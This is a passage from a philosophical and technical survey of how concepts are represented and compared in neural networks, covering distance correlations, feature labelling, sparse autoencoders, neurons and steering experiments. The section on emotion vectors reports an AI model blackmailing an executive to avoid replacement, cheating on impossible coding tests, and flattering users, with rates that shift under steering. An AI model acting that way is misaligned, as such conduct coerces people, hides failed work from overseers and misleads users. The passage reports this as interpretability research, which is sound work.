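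Laakso and Cottrell trained small networks to sort 627 colour samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. They presented the samples in four ways, which they likened to the senses of different species.

| Encoding | Input to the network |
|---|---|
| Real | Light intensity at 12 wavelengths, each scaled to between 0 and 1 |
| Binary | The same 12 intensities, each as an eight-digit binary number |
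| Gaussian | The same 12 intensities, each as a bump of activity over five inputs |
| Sequential | The three digits of the sample's number in a list sorted by colour |

They trained five networks on each encoding, each with three neurons in the middle layer. Among networks with the same encoding, every correlation between middle-layer distances was above 0.87. Between networks with different encodings, the correlations were above 0.8 when both encodings were real, binary or Gaussian, and somewhat lower when one was sequential.

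The agreement across encodings is less impressive than it looks, because distances between the raw inputs already correlated at nearly 1 for real and Gaussian, and at about 0.6 for binary with either of them. Only the sequential inputs were almost unrelated to the rest, so they are the true test of whether different "senses" lead to the same arrangement. In a second experiment, Laakso and Cottrell again compared a version of the sequential encoding with the real encoding, and the correlation between the middle layers was only about 0.3. They thought this was probably because they had trained these networks for less time.

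The second experiment had much better results when comparing networks with different numbers of neurons. Networks with one or two middle-layer neurons failed to learn the task. For those with three to ten, middle-layer distances had an average correlation of 0.93 with those of networks of other sizes, for each of the two encodings. The networks were not just copying their inputs, because their middle-layer distances had an average correlation with input distances of only 0.23 for the real encoding and 0.33 for the sequential one. These results answer the objection that spaces with different numbers of neurons cannot be compared.

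It does less to answer the Nebraska objection, because all the networks learned the same five labels from the same samples, so none had the equivalent of a belief about Guadalajara. Calvo Garzón argued more generally in *Connectionist Semantics and the Collateral Information Challenge* (2003) that Churchland could not use these simulations to answer the worry about differing background knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of two people's concepts of a grandmother. Their grandmothers differ in name, appearance, age and character, so if everything each person knows about their own grandmother counts towards the concept, the measured similarity will be very low.

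The shared labels alone also produce some of the correlation, because any network that sorts the samples correctly has to keep red samples apart from blue ones. If two networks each placed all samples of one colour at a single point, with the five points equally far apart, the correlation would be 1, but neither network would represent purple as closer to blue than to yellow.

### Symmetric structures

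That imaginary pair of networks also raises the permutation worry. We could swap the labels "red" and "blue" in one of them, or put all five labels in any of their 120 possible orders, without changing any distance. If meaning depends only on distances, nothing in such a network makes one cluster red and another blue.

Laakso and Cottrell paired points in different networks according to the colour sample that produced them. The philosopher Evan Tiffany objected that this pairing relies on causes outside the network, which looks like cheating if the theory is supposed to find meaning inside it. Churchland replied that the pairing can be done without labels. He imagined two networks that each sort photographs into four families, with one prototype per family, so that each network's prototypes form the corners of a solid. He would lay the longest edge of one solid along the longest edge of the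 other and rotate the first until the corners coincide, trying its mirror image as well. If the solids are identical and irregular, only one position fits, and the corners that meet represent corresponding concepts.

A symmetric solid fits in more than one position. Suppose pain and joy are each at distance 5 from calm and 8 from each other. Exchanging pain and joy leaves all three distances unchanged. Adding the concept "burn", at 2 from pain and 9 from joy, would break the symmetry. Adding "hug" as well, at 2 from joy and 9 from pain, could restore it, because we could then exchange pain with joy and burn with hug at the same time.

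Churchland accepted that a symmetric structure allows two equally good translations, but he thought perfect symmetry "spectacularly unlikely" in a trained network of any size. He compared such a case to a drawing of a bearded man that looks the same upside down because the beard becomes the hair, though we can still tell when two copies of that drawing are the same picture.

Churchland is probably right that exact symmetry is rare, but real networks don't match each other exactly, and near-symmetry can be enough to make the method match the wrong concepts. Suppose the distance between pain and joy is 8 in both of two networks. In the first, pain is 5.0 from calm and joy is 5.1 from calm, while in the second those two distances are swapped. The best fit, which is perfect, then pairs pain in each network with joy in the other. Churchland would have to say that the paired points have the same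 meaning, even though one is active on burns and the other on good news. Most people would say the method had made a mistake. Comparing thousands of concepts should make such mistakes less likely, provided that the larger structure has no near-symmetries.

### Whether the same structure is the same content

Fodor and Lepore did not think a better way of comparing structures would help, because they believed Churchland had confused two kinds of space. In a neural space, each dimension is a neuron, and a position records how active each neuron is. In a semantic space, each dimension is a property, such as hardness or weight, and a position records what someone believes about a thing. They thought Laakso and Cottrell had at most explained how creatures with different numbers of neurons can be in similar neural states. They compared this to explaining how valves and transistors can both be amplifiers,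 which has nothing in particular to do with meaning. In their view, Churchland still needed an argument that states with similar positions have similar contents.

They gave the example of two people who both locate rocks on the dimensions hard–soft, black–white and heavy–light, and who agree on all three. One of them has further dimensions and believes that rocks are more animate than turtles and as abstract as numbers. The smaller space fits inside the larger one, but it would be odd to say that the two people have similar concepts of a rock.

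This is a good objection to Churchland's suggestion that we compare the part two spaces have in common, but it works less well against the distance method, which uses all the dimensions of each space. For the person with the odd beliefs, rocks would be closer to animals and further from bricks, so the correlation would fall, as long as the comparison included animals and bricks. The method still has no threshold for how far the correlation can fall before the two people have different concepts.

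Churchland's broader reply was that Fodor and Lepore had the wrong idea of meaning. They took the content of a concept to be the thing in the world to which it is causally connected, while he took it to be the way the concept portrays the world, which philosophers call its sense. He imagined four vehicles with the same satellite navigation link. A car's computer stores a street map, a news helicopter's stores peaks and broadcast towers, a maintenance helicopter's stores sewers, and an enemy bomber's stores missile batteries. The same satellite signals activate a position on each map, but the maps mean different things. He concluded that the external cause of a state cannot determine its meaning.

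The example does show that a cause can fail to determine meaning, but structure can fail too, because very different things can share the same structure. If a network trained on smells happened to arrange mint, smoke, vanilla, vinegar and rose exactly as a colour network arranges its five colours, each network's map would match both the smells and the colours. The obvious way to tell the two sets of concepts apart is by what activates them, but that relies on causes, which Churchland wanted to do without.

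Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues showed that comparing distances in this way, which neuroscientists call representational similarity analysis, can also mislead researchers about the mechanisms of the systems they compare.

### Whether similarity of meaning is enough

Churchland could concede that no two networks have exactly the same concepts, but Fodor and Lepore argued that similar concepts are not enough, because the main tasks of a theory of meaning require sameness. One is to give truth conditions. The sentence "Nixon is dead" is true if and only if Nixon is dead. If the theory gave "dead" a property merely similar to being dead, such as lying in a coma on one's deathbed, the truth conditions would be wrong. Another is to explain behaviour. Someone who wants a diamond and believes that a shop sells diamonds will go in, but a belief about something merely similar to diamonds, such as zircons,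 would not explain the visit.

Both examples show that a concept must stay the same within one mind, but not that it must be the same in two minds. The buyer's desire and belief have to involve the same concept, but the jeweller's concept can differ a little. Likewise, two people's words for "dead" could each have exact conditions of use that differ only in rare medical cases, and the two people would seldom misunderstand each other. A network that uses one direction for pain in every sentence would have the sameness that the examples require, however other networks represent pain.

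Fodor and Lepore's argument about translation is harder to answer. A language has infinitely many sentences, so a translator has to work from the meanings of words and the ways they combine. If translated words are only similar in meaning to the originals, nothing guarantees that the translated sentences will be similar too. Meanings are similar only in particular respects, and the respect can change from one comparison to the next. "Cat" is similar to "leopard" because both refer to felines, and "leopard" is similar to "explosion" because both refer to dangerous things, but "cat" is not similar to "explosion".

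The same thing can happen with numbers. Suppose researchers decide that two networks share their concepts if their distances correlate at 0.9 or more. Network A could correlate with B at 0.9, and B with C at 0.9, while A and C correlate at only 0.62, the lowest possible value (0.9 × 0.9 − (1 − 0.9²)). This hardly matters when comparing two networks, but it matters a good deal for semantic markers, because Katz and Fodor's theory requires a single list for all languages, and a chain of resemblances does not provide one. Researchers could compare every network with one reference network instead, but their choice of reference would then partly determine which concepts count as shared.

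### What a perfect match would show

In one hypothetical case, researchers pair every feature in one model with a feature in another. The same inputs activate both features in each pair, the distances between features in one model match those between their counterparts in the other, and no other pairing fits.

Churchland would have to conclude that the two models have the same concepts, but not that the concepts are accurate, since both models could have the same errors. He would not have to conclude that people have these concepts too, unless the distances in human brains also matched.

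Fodor and Lepore could accept that the models share meanings because the same inputs activate paired features, but not because of the distances. On Fodor's theory, content depends on causes, although the features would also have to pass his test for telling errors from correct uses. A defender of that theory could say that Laakso and Cottrell's networks share the concept red, if they do, because of how red samples activate them, and that the distance from red to purple is irrelevant. Two networks with very different distances could therefore also share the concept red. If researchers found that two models' distances disagreed, Churchland would count this as evidence against shared concepts, but Fodor and Lepore would not.

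The two sides would also disagree about matching features in a model trained only on text and a model trained only on pictures. Suppose the distances between concepts were identical in both models, but descriptions of pain activated the feature in the text model, and photographs of wounds and grimaces activated the matching feature in the picture model. For Churchland, the two features would have the same meaning. A causal theorist would first have to show that both features are about pain itself, rather than talk of pain in one model and how injuries look in the other.

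## Recording studies: what makes a feature active

Researchers need to know what activates two features before asking whether both mean pain. Recording studies measure this without changing anything inside the network, and most labels on concept features come from these studies.

### How a feature gets its label

Labelling starts from the passages that activate a feature most strongly, as it did for the Golden Gate Bridge latent. A person, or more often a language model, reads these passages and writes a short description. If they describe burns, migraines and toothache, the description might be "physical pain".

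Researchers then need to test the description on passages that weren't used to write it. In a detection test, a language model acting as a judge reads the description and predicts which new passages will activate the feature. A simulation test is harder because the judge has to predict how active the feature will be on every token. The description "physical pain" may be enough to identify a passage about a burn, but not to predict whether the feature is most active on "burn", "hurt" or the full stop.

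Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, ran both tests on neurons in the language model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Their judge distinguished passages that activated a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. For the simulation test, they switched a neuron off, which made the model's predictions worse, and then substituted the activity the judge had predicted. This undid 73% of the reversible damage. The detection score would probably have been lower against near misses, because a judge can tell a passage about toothache from one about tax law without knowing whether the neuron also responds to grief.

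A description of what activates a feature can also leave out what the feature contributes. An MLP neuron adds a fixed vector, multiplied by its activity, to the residual stream. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in a Llama model that adds "John" in two unrelated contexts, one about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the other about who wrote the fourth Gospel. The automated description of what activates this neuron does not mention John.

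*What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) labels latents from the weights instead of from recordings. Liu and Deng compared the direction each latent adds to the residual stream with the vectors the model uses to choose its next token, to list the tokens that the latent makes more likely. For one latent, the list included "freezer", "refrigeration", "ice" and "frozen". They counted a latent as semantic if its top ten tokens were similar both in spelling and in the model's own vectors, and if its effect was concentrated on few tokens. About a quarter of the latents passed in each of two Gemma 2 models.

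That fraction depends heavily on the cut-offs. Liu and Deng set each cut-off at the median for a single reference layer, so at most half of that layer's latents could pass. The spelling test also counts against a latent that promotes "ache", "sore" and "hurt", which are related in meaning but spelled differently. Some of the latents that failed may affect the model in another way, such as by influencing which earlier tokens the next attention step draws on, and a label naming a concept would describe them badly.

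### Why the strongest examples mislead

Suppose a feature is active on 90% of tokens that concern pain and on only 1% of all other tokens. That sounds like an excellent pain feature. But if only one token in 1,000 concerns pain, a million tokens of ordinary text contain 1,000 pain tokens and 999,000 others. The feature is active on 900 of the former and 9,990 of the latter:

$$P(\text{pain} \mid \text{active}) = \frac{900}{900 + 9{,}990} \approx 0.083$$

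So when the feature is active, the token concerns pain only about 8% of the time.

Looking only at the strongest examples can hide this completely. Suppose the feature is strongly active on 60% of pain tokens and 0.01% of the others. That gives 600 pain tokens and about 100 others, so 86% of the strongly active tokens are pain tokens, although 40% of pain tokens are missed. The twenty strongest passages might all be about pain, and someone who labels the feature from them would never see the 9,990 other cases.

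A balanced test set hides the problem too. With 1,000 pain tokens and 1,000 others, the same feature would be active on 900 of the pain tokens and 10 of the others, so about 99% of the tokens that activate it would be pain tokens. The AUC has the same limitation, because it doesn't depend on how common the concept is. Researchers have to sample ordinary text at every level of the feature's activity to find out what that activity usually indicates. They also have to start from examples of the concept and count how many the feature misses.

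### Controls for recordings

A label may be accurate because the feature responds to something that accompanies the concept rather than to the concept itself. Matched stimuli address the most obvious alternatives, such as topic, length and tone, by keeping them the same in the examples and the controls. "The nurse hurt the patient" and "The patient hurt the nurse" contain the same words, so a feature that distinguishes them must respond to more than vocabulary. However, researchers can only match stimuli for differences they have thought of.

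A probe may also have learned the task itself, rather than reading the answer from the network. In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a check for this called a control task. They gave every word a random label, so that "dog" might always be a 3 and "run" always a 1. Because the labels are random, a probe can only get them right by memorising which word has which. Suppose a probe scores 97% on parts of speech and 93% on random labels. It can memorise arbitrary labels well, so its 97% is weak evidence about the network. A simpler probe with scores of 95% and 65% would be better evidence, despite its lower score on parts of speech.

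The corresponding check for SAEs is to train one on a network that has learned nothing. Thomas Heap and colleagues did this in 2025, using transformers with random weights. An automated labelling procedure gave the resulting latents scores similar to those of latents from trained transformers. Even a random transformer starts with a fixed vector for each token and adds to it, so later layers can still carry a recognisable trace of the word "pain". If a latent picks up that trace, "the word *pain*" is an accurate label for it. A latent can therefore get a high labelling score even when the network hasn't learned the concept.

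### How much static word vectors can do

Researchers can use static word embeddings to test whether a result requires a network that reads words in context. In *World Properties without World Models*, Elan Barenholtz used them to rerun published analyses of place, time and emotion, as well as the pain analysis. In the pain analysis, the static embeddings recovered part of the separation.

The place and time data came from Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark, who had trained linear probes on the activations of Llama-2 models as they processed names. The probes predicted where a place was and when a historical figure had died. Gurnee and Tegmark took this as evidence that the models had learned more than "superficial statistics". Barenholtz took 39,585 of their places and 37,539 of their historical figures, replaced each name with the average of its words' static vectors, and fitted the same kind of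 linear regression. The $R^2$ score is the share of the variation the predictions account for, so it is 0 for always guessing the average and 1 for perfect predictions.

Averaged word vectors predicted coordinates with an $R^2$ of 0.50 to 0.59 and year of death with an $R^2$ of 0.42 to 0.57, depending on the embedding. The words that lie close to the names help explain these results. Names of places further east were closer to British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising", and names of places further west were closer to American universities such as "purdue". Together, these words provide a good deal of information about where a place is, even though none of them is a coordinate.

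Averaging merges things that share a name, so "Georgia" gets one vector for both the country and the American state. Barenholtz therefore also tried vectors for individual Wikipedia articles. These are also static, and come from the words around links to an article and from the articles it is linked with. The table compares results on the held-out names that have such a vector.

| Source of the prediction | $R^2$, latitude / longitude | Median error | $R^2$, year of death | Median error |
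|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged word vectors (GloVe) | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.54 | 175 years |
| Wikipedia article vectors | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.80 | 109 years |
| Pythia-2.8B activations | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.74 | 124 years |
| Llama-2-7B activations | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km | 0.82 | 84 years |

The article vectors do about as well as Pythia on coordinates and about as well as Llama on year of death. Llama is clearly better at locating places, with less than a third of the median error. But a high $R^2$ doesn't require locating places within their countries. Always predicting the average coordinates of a place's country would score 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude. Within countries, Llama's predicted latitudes had a correlation of only about 0.35 with the true ones, compared with 0.06 for GloVe. Within centuries, no predicted order of people's deaths had a correlation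 above 0.14 with the true order.

Barenholtz then held out whole continents, training the probe on four and testing it on the fifth. Every method did worse than guessing the average location of the places in the test. The language models did a little better on held-out periods of history, with an $R^2$ of 0.19 for Llama and 0.11 for Pythia, while the static vectors scored below zero. If Llama had a world map laid out along straight axes, a probe trained on four continents should have worked on the fifth. Llama could still have a map of another shape, because a linear rule that fits part of a curved map can be very inaccurate elsewhere.

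For the emotion analysis, Barenholtz examined a precaution from Anthropic's study of emotion directions in Claude. Anthropic's prompt for generating test stories forbade the writer to use the emotion's name or any direct synonym. Anthropic has not released the stories, so Barenholtz used 709 others, covering 12 emotions, that an independent replication had generated with the same prompt. On new topics, averaged word vectors separated each emotion from the other eleven with a mean AUC of 0.84 to 0.88. They picked the right emotion out of twelve for 41% to 51% of the stories, compared with 11% for always choosing the most common emotion. Even directions built only from the vectors for the emotions' names had an AUC of 0.75 to 0.80.

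Banning the emotion word fails as a control because the stories are still full of words that often occur near it. In Anthropic's example for "desperate", a man has lost his job and his wife and is about to be arrested. The result was similar for ordinary writing. On Reddit comments labelled with 27 emotions, deleting every comment that contained an emotion word or a synonym lowered the AUC by only about 0.01. However, the analysis didn't include a language model's score on the same stories, so it can't show how much Claude's directions capture beyond vocabulary.

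Barenholtz does not conclude that language models lack models of the world. Their advantage could come from richer word associations or from something of a different kind, and these comparisons don't show which. The largest model tested was Llama-2-7B, which is small and old by current standards. The test also favored the article vectors, because ambiguous names like Georgia were already resolved for them and they were trained on Wikipedia, the source of the test data. But averaging discards word order, so it probably understates what word associations can do. Barenholtz thinks better evidence would come from items whose location or date differs from what their wording suggests, and from interventions.

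These findings are compatible with Katz and Fodor's theory. They attached semantic markers to dictionary entries, so a fixed vector for each word is a natural place to look for something like them. But their theory also uses the rest of the sentence to choose between a word's senses. A static embedding can't do that, because it has the same vector for "sharp" in "a sharp pain" and "a sharp suit". Since a network can use the surrounding words, recordings of ambiguous words are a better test of what it adds to a static embedding than recordings of place names.

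### Latents that split a concept or miss part of it

SAEs have a further problem, which comes from the way they learn. Suppose a network represents "migraine" by adding two perpendicular directions of length 1. One direction, $p$, stands for pain, and the other, $m$, stands for whatever else is special about migraines. An SAE can rebuild the activation $p + m$ perfectly in two ways:

| Dictionary | Active latents | Strength of each | Sum of strengths |
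|---|---|---|---|
| Separate latents for $p$ and $m$ | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| One "migraine" latent along $(p + m)/\sqrt{2}$ | 1 | $\sqrt{2}$ | about 1.41 |

Training penalises the sum of the strengths, so it favours the single latent. The pain latent can then be active on burns and toothache but inactive on "migraine", even though the network's activation for "migraine" contains the pain direction at full strength and a probe along $p$ would detect it.

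In 2024, David Chanin and colleagues studied spelling, where the right answer is not in dispute, and found a latent that was active on most words beginning with "s" but not on "short", which had its own latent. They called this absorption. It is easy to overlook when reading only the examples that activate a latent most strongly, because those never include the examples the latent misses.

Splitting is the more visible problem. When researchers train a larger dictionary on the same network, one latent for pain may split into several, such as separate latents for headaches, childbirth and sports injuries. Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic described the effect in 2023. The researcher's choice of dictionary size therefore partly determines whether the network seems to have one pain feature or several. If a second network appears to lack a general pain latent, the reason may be its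 SAE rather than a gap in what the network learned.

### The dispute over neurons

Neurons avoid both problems because they are parts of the network itself. Researchers mostly gave up on them because they seemed impossible to interpret. Bricken and colleagues graded neurons in a small language model from 0 to 14, and the median neuron got 0, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. In an OpenAI project from the same year, only about 1.7% of neurons were interpretable by the most generous measure.

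In the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata, now at the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that the field misread this evidence. Cammarata counts the positive and negative sides of each neuron separately and calls them poles. In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of poles had one main job, another 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained. Apparent mixtures often turned out to be one idea that had broadened. For example, a neuron that began by detecting the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

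The essay also revisits InceptionV1, the image network that supplied much of the early evidence for superposition. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret. More recent improvements in architecture raised that to 99% to 100%, with no change in the network's size or training data. If the network had been mixing concepts because it had too few neurons, the same number of neurons should have produced the same mixtures. This is good evidence that superposition was the wrong explanation for that network. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found neurons a poor basis for explaining AlexNet, another early image network, which fits this result if the ease of interpreting neurons depends on the architecture, as it may.

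Tigges and colleagues provide more detailed evidence from language models. They set the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations they studied to zero, and the model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, rose by only 2.9%. They also traced what drove each neuron and what its output affected. Most neurons had either one role or one that mattered far more than the rest. If weak activity has little effect on the network, and most of the 9,990 wrong cases in the earlier example are weak, those cases might not matter much.

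Shone and Dunlap reached a similar conclusion by looking at what neurons contribute to a model's output. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or less of the cases they sampled. By this standard, the "John" neuron does one thing, although the texts that activate it look unrelated. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that MLP neurons give as sparse a description of a model's computation as SAE latents do, which removes one of the main reasons for preferring latents.

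The strongest reply so far concerns how many neurons a model needs. Tigges and colleagues used a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small MLPs while one shared MLP processes every token. They left the shared MLP untouched. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, the pseudonymous inneratom-ai (2026) calculates that their rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons, not 7.8%, once the shared MLP is included.

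The same post reports tests on 23 models, which measured how many neurons each had to keep for its loss to rise by no more than 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 neurons per token to about 286,000, an average of roughly 4,600 in each of the largest model's 62 layers. The SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet had fewer than 300 active latents per token. The comparison favors the SAEs, which could leave up to 35% of the variation in their layer unexplained, but it shows why a short list of latents is attractive. Even if every neuron had a clear label, 4,600 labels per layer for a single token would be too many for a person to read in practice.

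Routing tokens may also make neurons look more selective than they are, because a neuron that only receives medical text will seem to specialise in medicine. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai sorted the same tokens with an ordinary clustering method instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. Nobody has yet reported this check for the model that Tigges and colleagues studied. The 90% figure is also less firm than it sounds, because it depends on how much weak activity one counts and what one regards as a single job, as Cammarata acknowledges.

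Even a readable neuron may not be the network's feature for a concept. Shone and Dunlap found that they usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, although most of those neurons represented concepts related to the fact. Similarly, a model could have separate neurons for burns, groaning and painkillers but none for pain in general. The best candidate for a pain feature would then be a direction that combines those neurons.

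The choice of unit also depends on the part of the network. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects superposition in the residual stream but not in the MLPs, partly because the residual stream needs it much more and partly because having it everywhere would cause too much interference. If that is right, researchers can search an MLP for concepts by reading its neurons, and a match between neurons in two networks won't depend on how a dictionary was trained. They still need directions or SAEs for the residual stream, whose axes have no special status.

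Labelled examples still help when the concept is known in advance. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) chose neurons for detecting harmful text by reading what activated each one and what it contributed. These neurons generally did better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

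## Intervention studies: what a feature does

Suppose a feature is active whenever a text mentions France. Later layers may use it to answer questions about France, or they may ignore it, and the feature's recorded activity is the same either way. Researchers test this by changing the feature while the model runs and checking whether the output changes.

### Steering, ablation and exchange

Steering adds the feature's direction $v$ to an activation $h$, with a number $\alpha$ that sets the strength:

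$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

If intervening on a feature makes the model start writing about France, the feature can produce that effect. Something else may normally produce it, though, just as an engine normally moves a car even though a push can too.

Ablation removes the feature. If $v$ has length 1, researchers subtract the part of the activation that lies along it:

$$h' = h - (h \cdot v)\,v$$

To test what a latent does, researchers set its strength to zero. If the model can then no longer name the capital of France, it needed the latent to do so, at least on the prompts tested. If the model still answers "Paris", the result is harder to interpret, because later layers may have recovered the country from other information.

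An exchange replaces the feature's value with the value it has on a different input. If a feature represents the country being discussed, then inserting its value from a sentence about China into a sentence about France should change the network's answer from "Paris" to "Beijing". This is usually the most convincing of the three interventions because it tests for a specific new answer, and damage that easily stops a network from answering "Paris" will rarely make it answer "Beijing".

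In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", and the model's top answer was "8". The model had to identify the animal to answer, although "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. They swapped the strengths of the directions for "spider" and "ant" within each activation.

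With invented numbers, let the spider direction be (1, 0, 0), the ant direction (0.6, 0.8, 0) and the activation (5.6, 0.8, 4). This activation consists of 5 times the spider direction, 1 times the ant direction, and a remainder of (0, 0, 4). After the swap it consists of 1 times the spider direction, 5 times the ant direction and the same remainder, which comes to (4, 4, 4). In general,

$$h' = h + V(\sigma(c) - c)$$

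where the columns of $V$ are the two directions, $c$ is the pair of strengths, here (5, 1), and $\sigma$ reverses the pair. The remainder stands for everything else the model has computed about the sentence, such as that it asks for a number of legs. Later layers then continue from the altered activations. In the real experiment, the top answer changed from "8" to "6".

Gurnee and colleagues also swapped directions between two prompts. Both prompts listed past choices between A and B, ending in A, but the last outcome was described as having made the model happy in one and sad in the other. The model chose A again in the happy version and switched to B in the sad one. When the researchers replaced each prompt's directions for repeating or switching with those from the other prompt, both choices reversed.

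### Emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5

*Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) used steering to test whether representations of emotions affect what Claude Sonnet 4.5 does. This is the Anthropic study whose story-writing prompt Barenholtz tested with static word vectors. It covers 171 emotion words, such as "afraid" and "worthless".

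Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 12 stories on each of 100 topics for each emotion, about 205,000 stories in all. Sofroniew and colleagues averaged the model's activations over each story from the 50th token onwards, when the emotion should have become apparent. To get each emotion's vector, they subtracted the mean across all the emotions from the mean for that emotion's stories. They then removed from the vectors the directions that accounted for half of the variation in the model's activations on unemotional dialogues. Most of their results come from a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model.

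On other documents, the vectors were most active on passages that illustrated the matching emotion. A harder test used prompts that differed only in one digit of a Tylenol dose. In each prompt, the user says they feel great after taking the drug and asks for help getting more. When the dose rose from 1,000 to a life-threatening 8,000 milligrams, the "terrified" vector became more active in the later layers, even though the user sounded just as cheerful. Averaged word vectors would hardly change between these prompts, so this result is better evidence than the stories that the model interprets words in context.

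In early layers, the vector for an emotion was about equally active on the emotion word whether the user reported feeling the emotion or not feeling it. In later layers, its activity on that word dropped to nearly zero when the user reported not feeling the emotion. The vector thus behaves like a feature for mentions of an emotion in early layers and more like a feature for someone having the emotion in later ones.

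The vectors followed whichever emotion was relevant to the text, whether it belonged to the user, a fictional character or the assistant. Activity at the last token before the model's reply had a correlation of 0.87 with activity during the reply, compared with 0.59 for activity at the end of the user's message. Sofroniew and colleagues also trained a classifier to find a signal that would stay active for as long as a character had an emotion, but the ordinary texts that activated it most had little emotional content.

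One experiment tested whether the vectors affect preferences. The model chose between 64 activities, two at a time, and its choices were converted into Elo ratings like those of chess players. Activities that activated the "blissful" vector tended to have high ratings (a correlation of 0.71), and those that activated "hostile" tended to have low ones (−0.74). Steering with "blissful" while the model read an activity raised its rating by 212 points on average, and steering with "hostile" lowered it by 303. On the usual Elo scale, if the model chose an activity over another half the time, a gain of 212 points would raise that to 77%.

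The effects on misconduct were larger. In one scenario, the model is an email assistant that learns it is about to be replaced, and that the executive in charge of replacing it is having an affair. Sofroniew and colleagues used an early version of Sonnet 4.5 here, because the final version recognised the scenario as a test too often to blackmail anyone. In another scenario, the model has to write code that adds up a list faster than Python can. It can admit that this is impossible, or cheat with a shortcut that works only for the kind of list in the tests. The table shows how often the model misbehaved at a steering strength of 0.05, where the added vector is 5% as long as an average activation.

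| | No steering | Towards "desperate" | Away from "desperate" | Towards "calm" | Away from "calm" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackmail | 22% | 72% | 0% | 0% | 66% |
| Cheating on the list task | 30% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Across seven impossible coding tasks, cheating rose from about 5% with strong steering away from "desperate" to about 70% with strong steering towards it. Steering towards "happy" and steering towards "sad" both reduced blackmail, so unpleasant emotions do not always cause bad behaviour. Steering towards "happy", "loving" or "calm" made the model more likely to flatter users and give in to them, while steering away from these emotions made it harsher. For example, the model responded by default with polite doubt to a user who thought their paintings predicted the future, but called the paintings a "profound gift" when the "loving" vector was added.

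Sofroniew and colleagues conclude that the model has "functional emotions", meaning that its representations of emotion concepts produce behaviour modelled on that of people with an emotion. They do not conclude that it feels anything. The vectors apply equally to all characters and track no lasting state, and the model has no body. They also expect that many other representations contribute to blackmail and cheating, and that the vectors still contain some accidental features of the stories. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) finds even the functional claim only partly supported. In people, emotions have variable neural signatures and reorganise attention, motivation and the speed of decisions, whereas Claude's vectors mainly alter what it writes. A person can understand jealousy without being jealous, so this objection weakens the claim that the model has concepts of emotions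 much less.

### Concepts a model is ready to put into words

Sofroniew and colleagues chose their concepts in advance. Gurnee and colleagues instead computed a direction for every token in the model's vocabulary, using a method they call the Jacobian lens.

The method starts with a small change to one number in an activation at layer $\ell$. Later layers pass the change on, so that it slightly alters the activations at the final layer, both at the same token and at later ones. The Jacobian is the table of these effects, with one entry for each pair of an early number and a final number. Gurnee and colleagues averaged it over 1,000 prompts and over all pairs of positions $t$ and $t'$ where $t'$ is not earlier than $t$:

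$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right]$$

They then multiplied $J_\ell$ by the matrix $W_U$, which the model uses to turn its final activation into a score for each possible next token. Each row of $W_U J_\ell$ is the direction for one token. The dot product of an activation with the "spider" row estimates how much, in an average context, the activation would raise the score of "spider" at the current position or a later one.

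Without the averaging, the method could not separate a concept from its use in one sentence. In the prompt about webs, a push towards "spider" also raises the score of "8", but in most other texts it does not. Averaging removes most of these local effects and leaves a general tendency to say "spider". However, the lens has no direction for a concept that takes several tokens to name, and it produces mostly noise in the first third of the layers. Researchers can also use the lens to label directions that they found by other means. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) does this by ranking the tokens whose lens vectors best match a direction.

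Gurnee and colleagues first tested whether these vectors control what the model reports. They asked the model to think of a sport and then name it. "Soccer" was prominent in the lens just before the answer, and swapping it for "Rugby" made the model answer "Rugby". Some success was guaranteed, since the vectors are defined by their effects on output. For a fairer test, they made concept vectors without the lens, using the model's activations when it was asked to talk about each concept. They split each vector into a part built from 16 lens vectors, which held only 6% to 7% of its variance, and the remainder, then scaled both parts to the same size. Swapping the lens part put the new concept among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainder.

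Reasoning is a stronger test, because the concept never has to appear in the output. On 50 two-step questions like the one about the spider, swapping the unstated middle step changed the answer to match in 70% of trials for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54% for the smaller Haiku 4.5. Swapping the animals took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swapping the answers directly, which suggests that the model uses the animal to compute the number. This is evidence against the possibility that the "spider" vector contains a little of "8" and the "ant" vector a little of "6", in which case the swap would insert the answer itself.

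The same swap can change the answers to several questions. Replacing "France" with "China" changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent to the ones for China, though this was one of the better cases. Across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and number words, 76 of 192 swaps produced the right new answer, or 101 at double strength. Most failures involved concepts that were only weakly present in the lens before the swap, and number words did worst.

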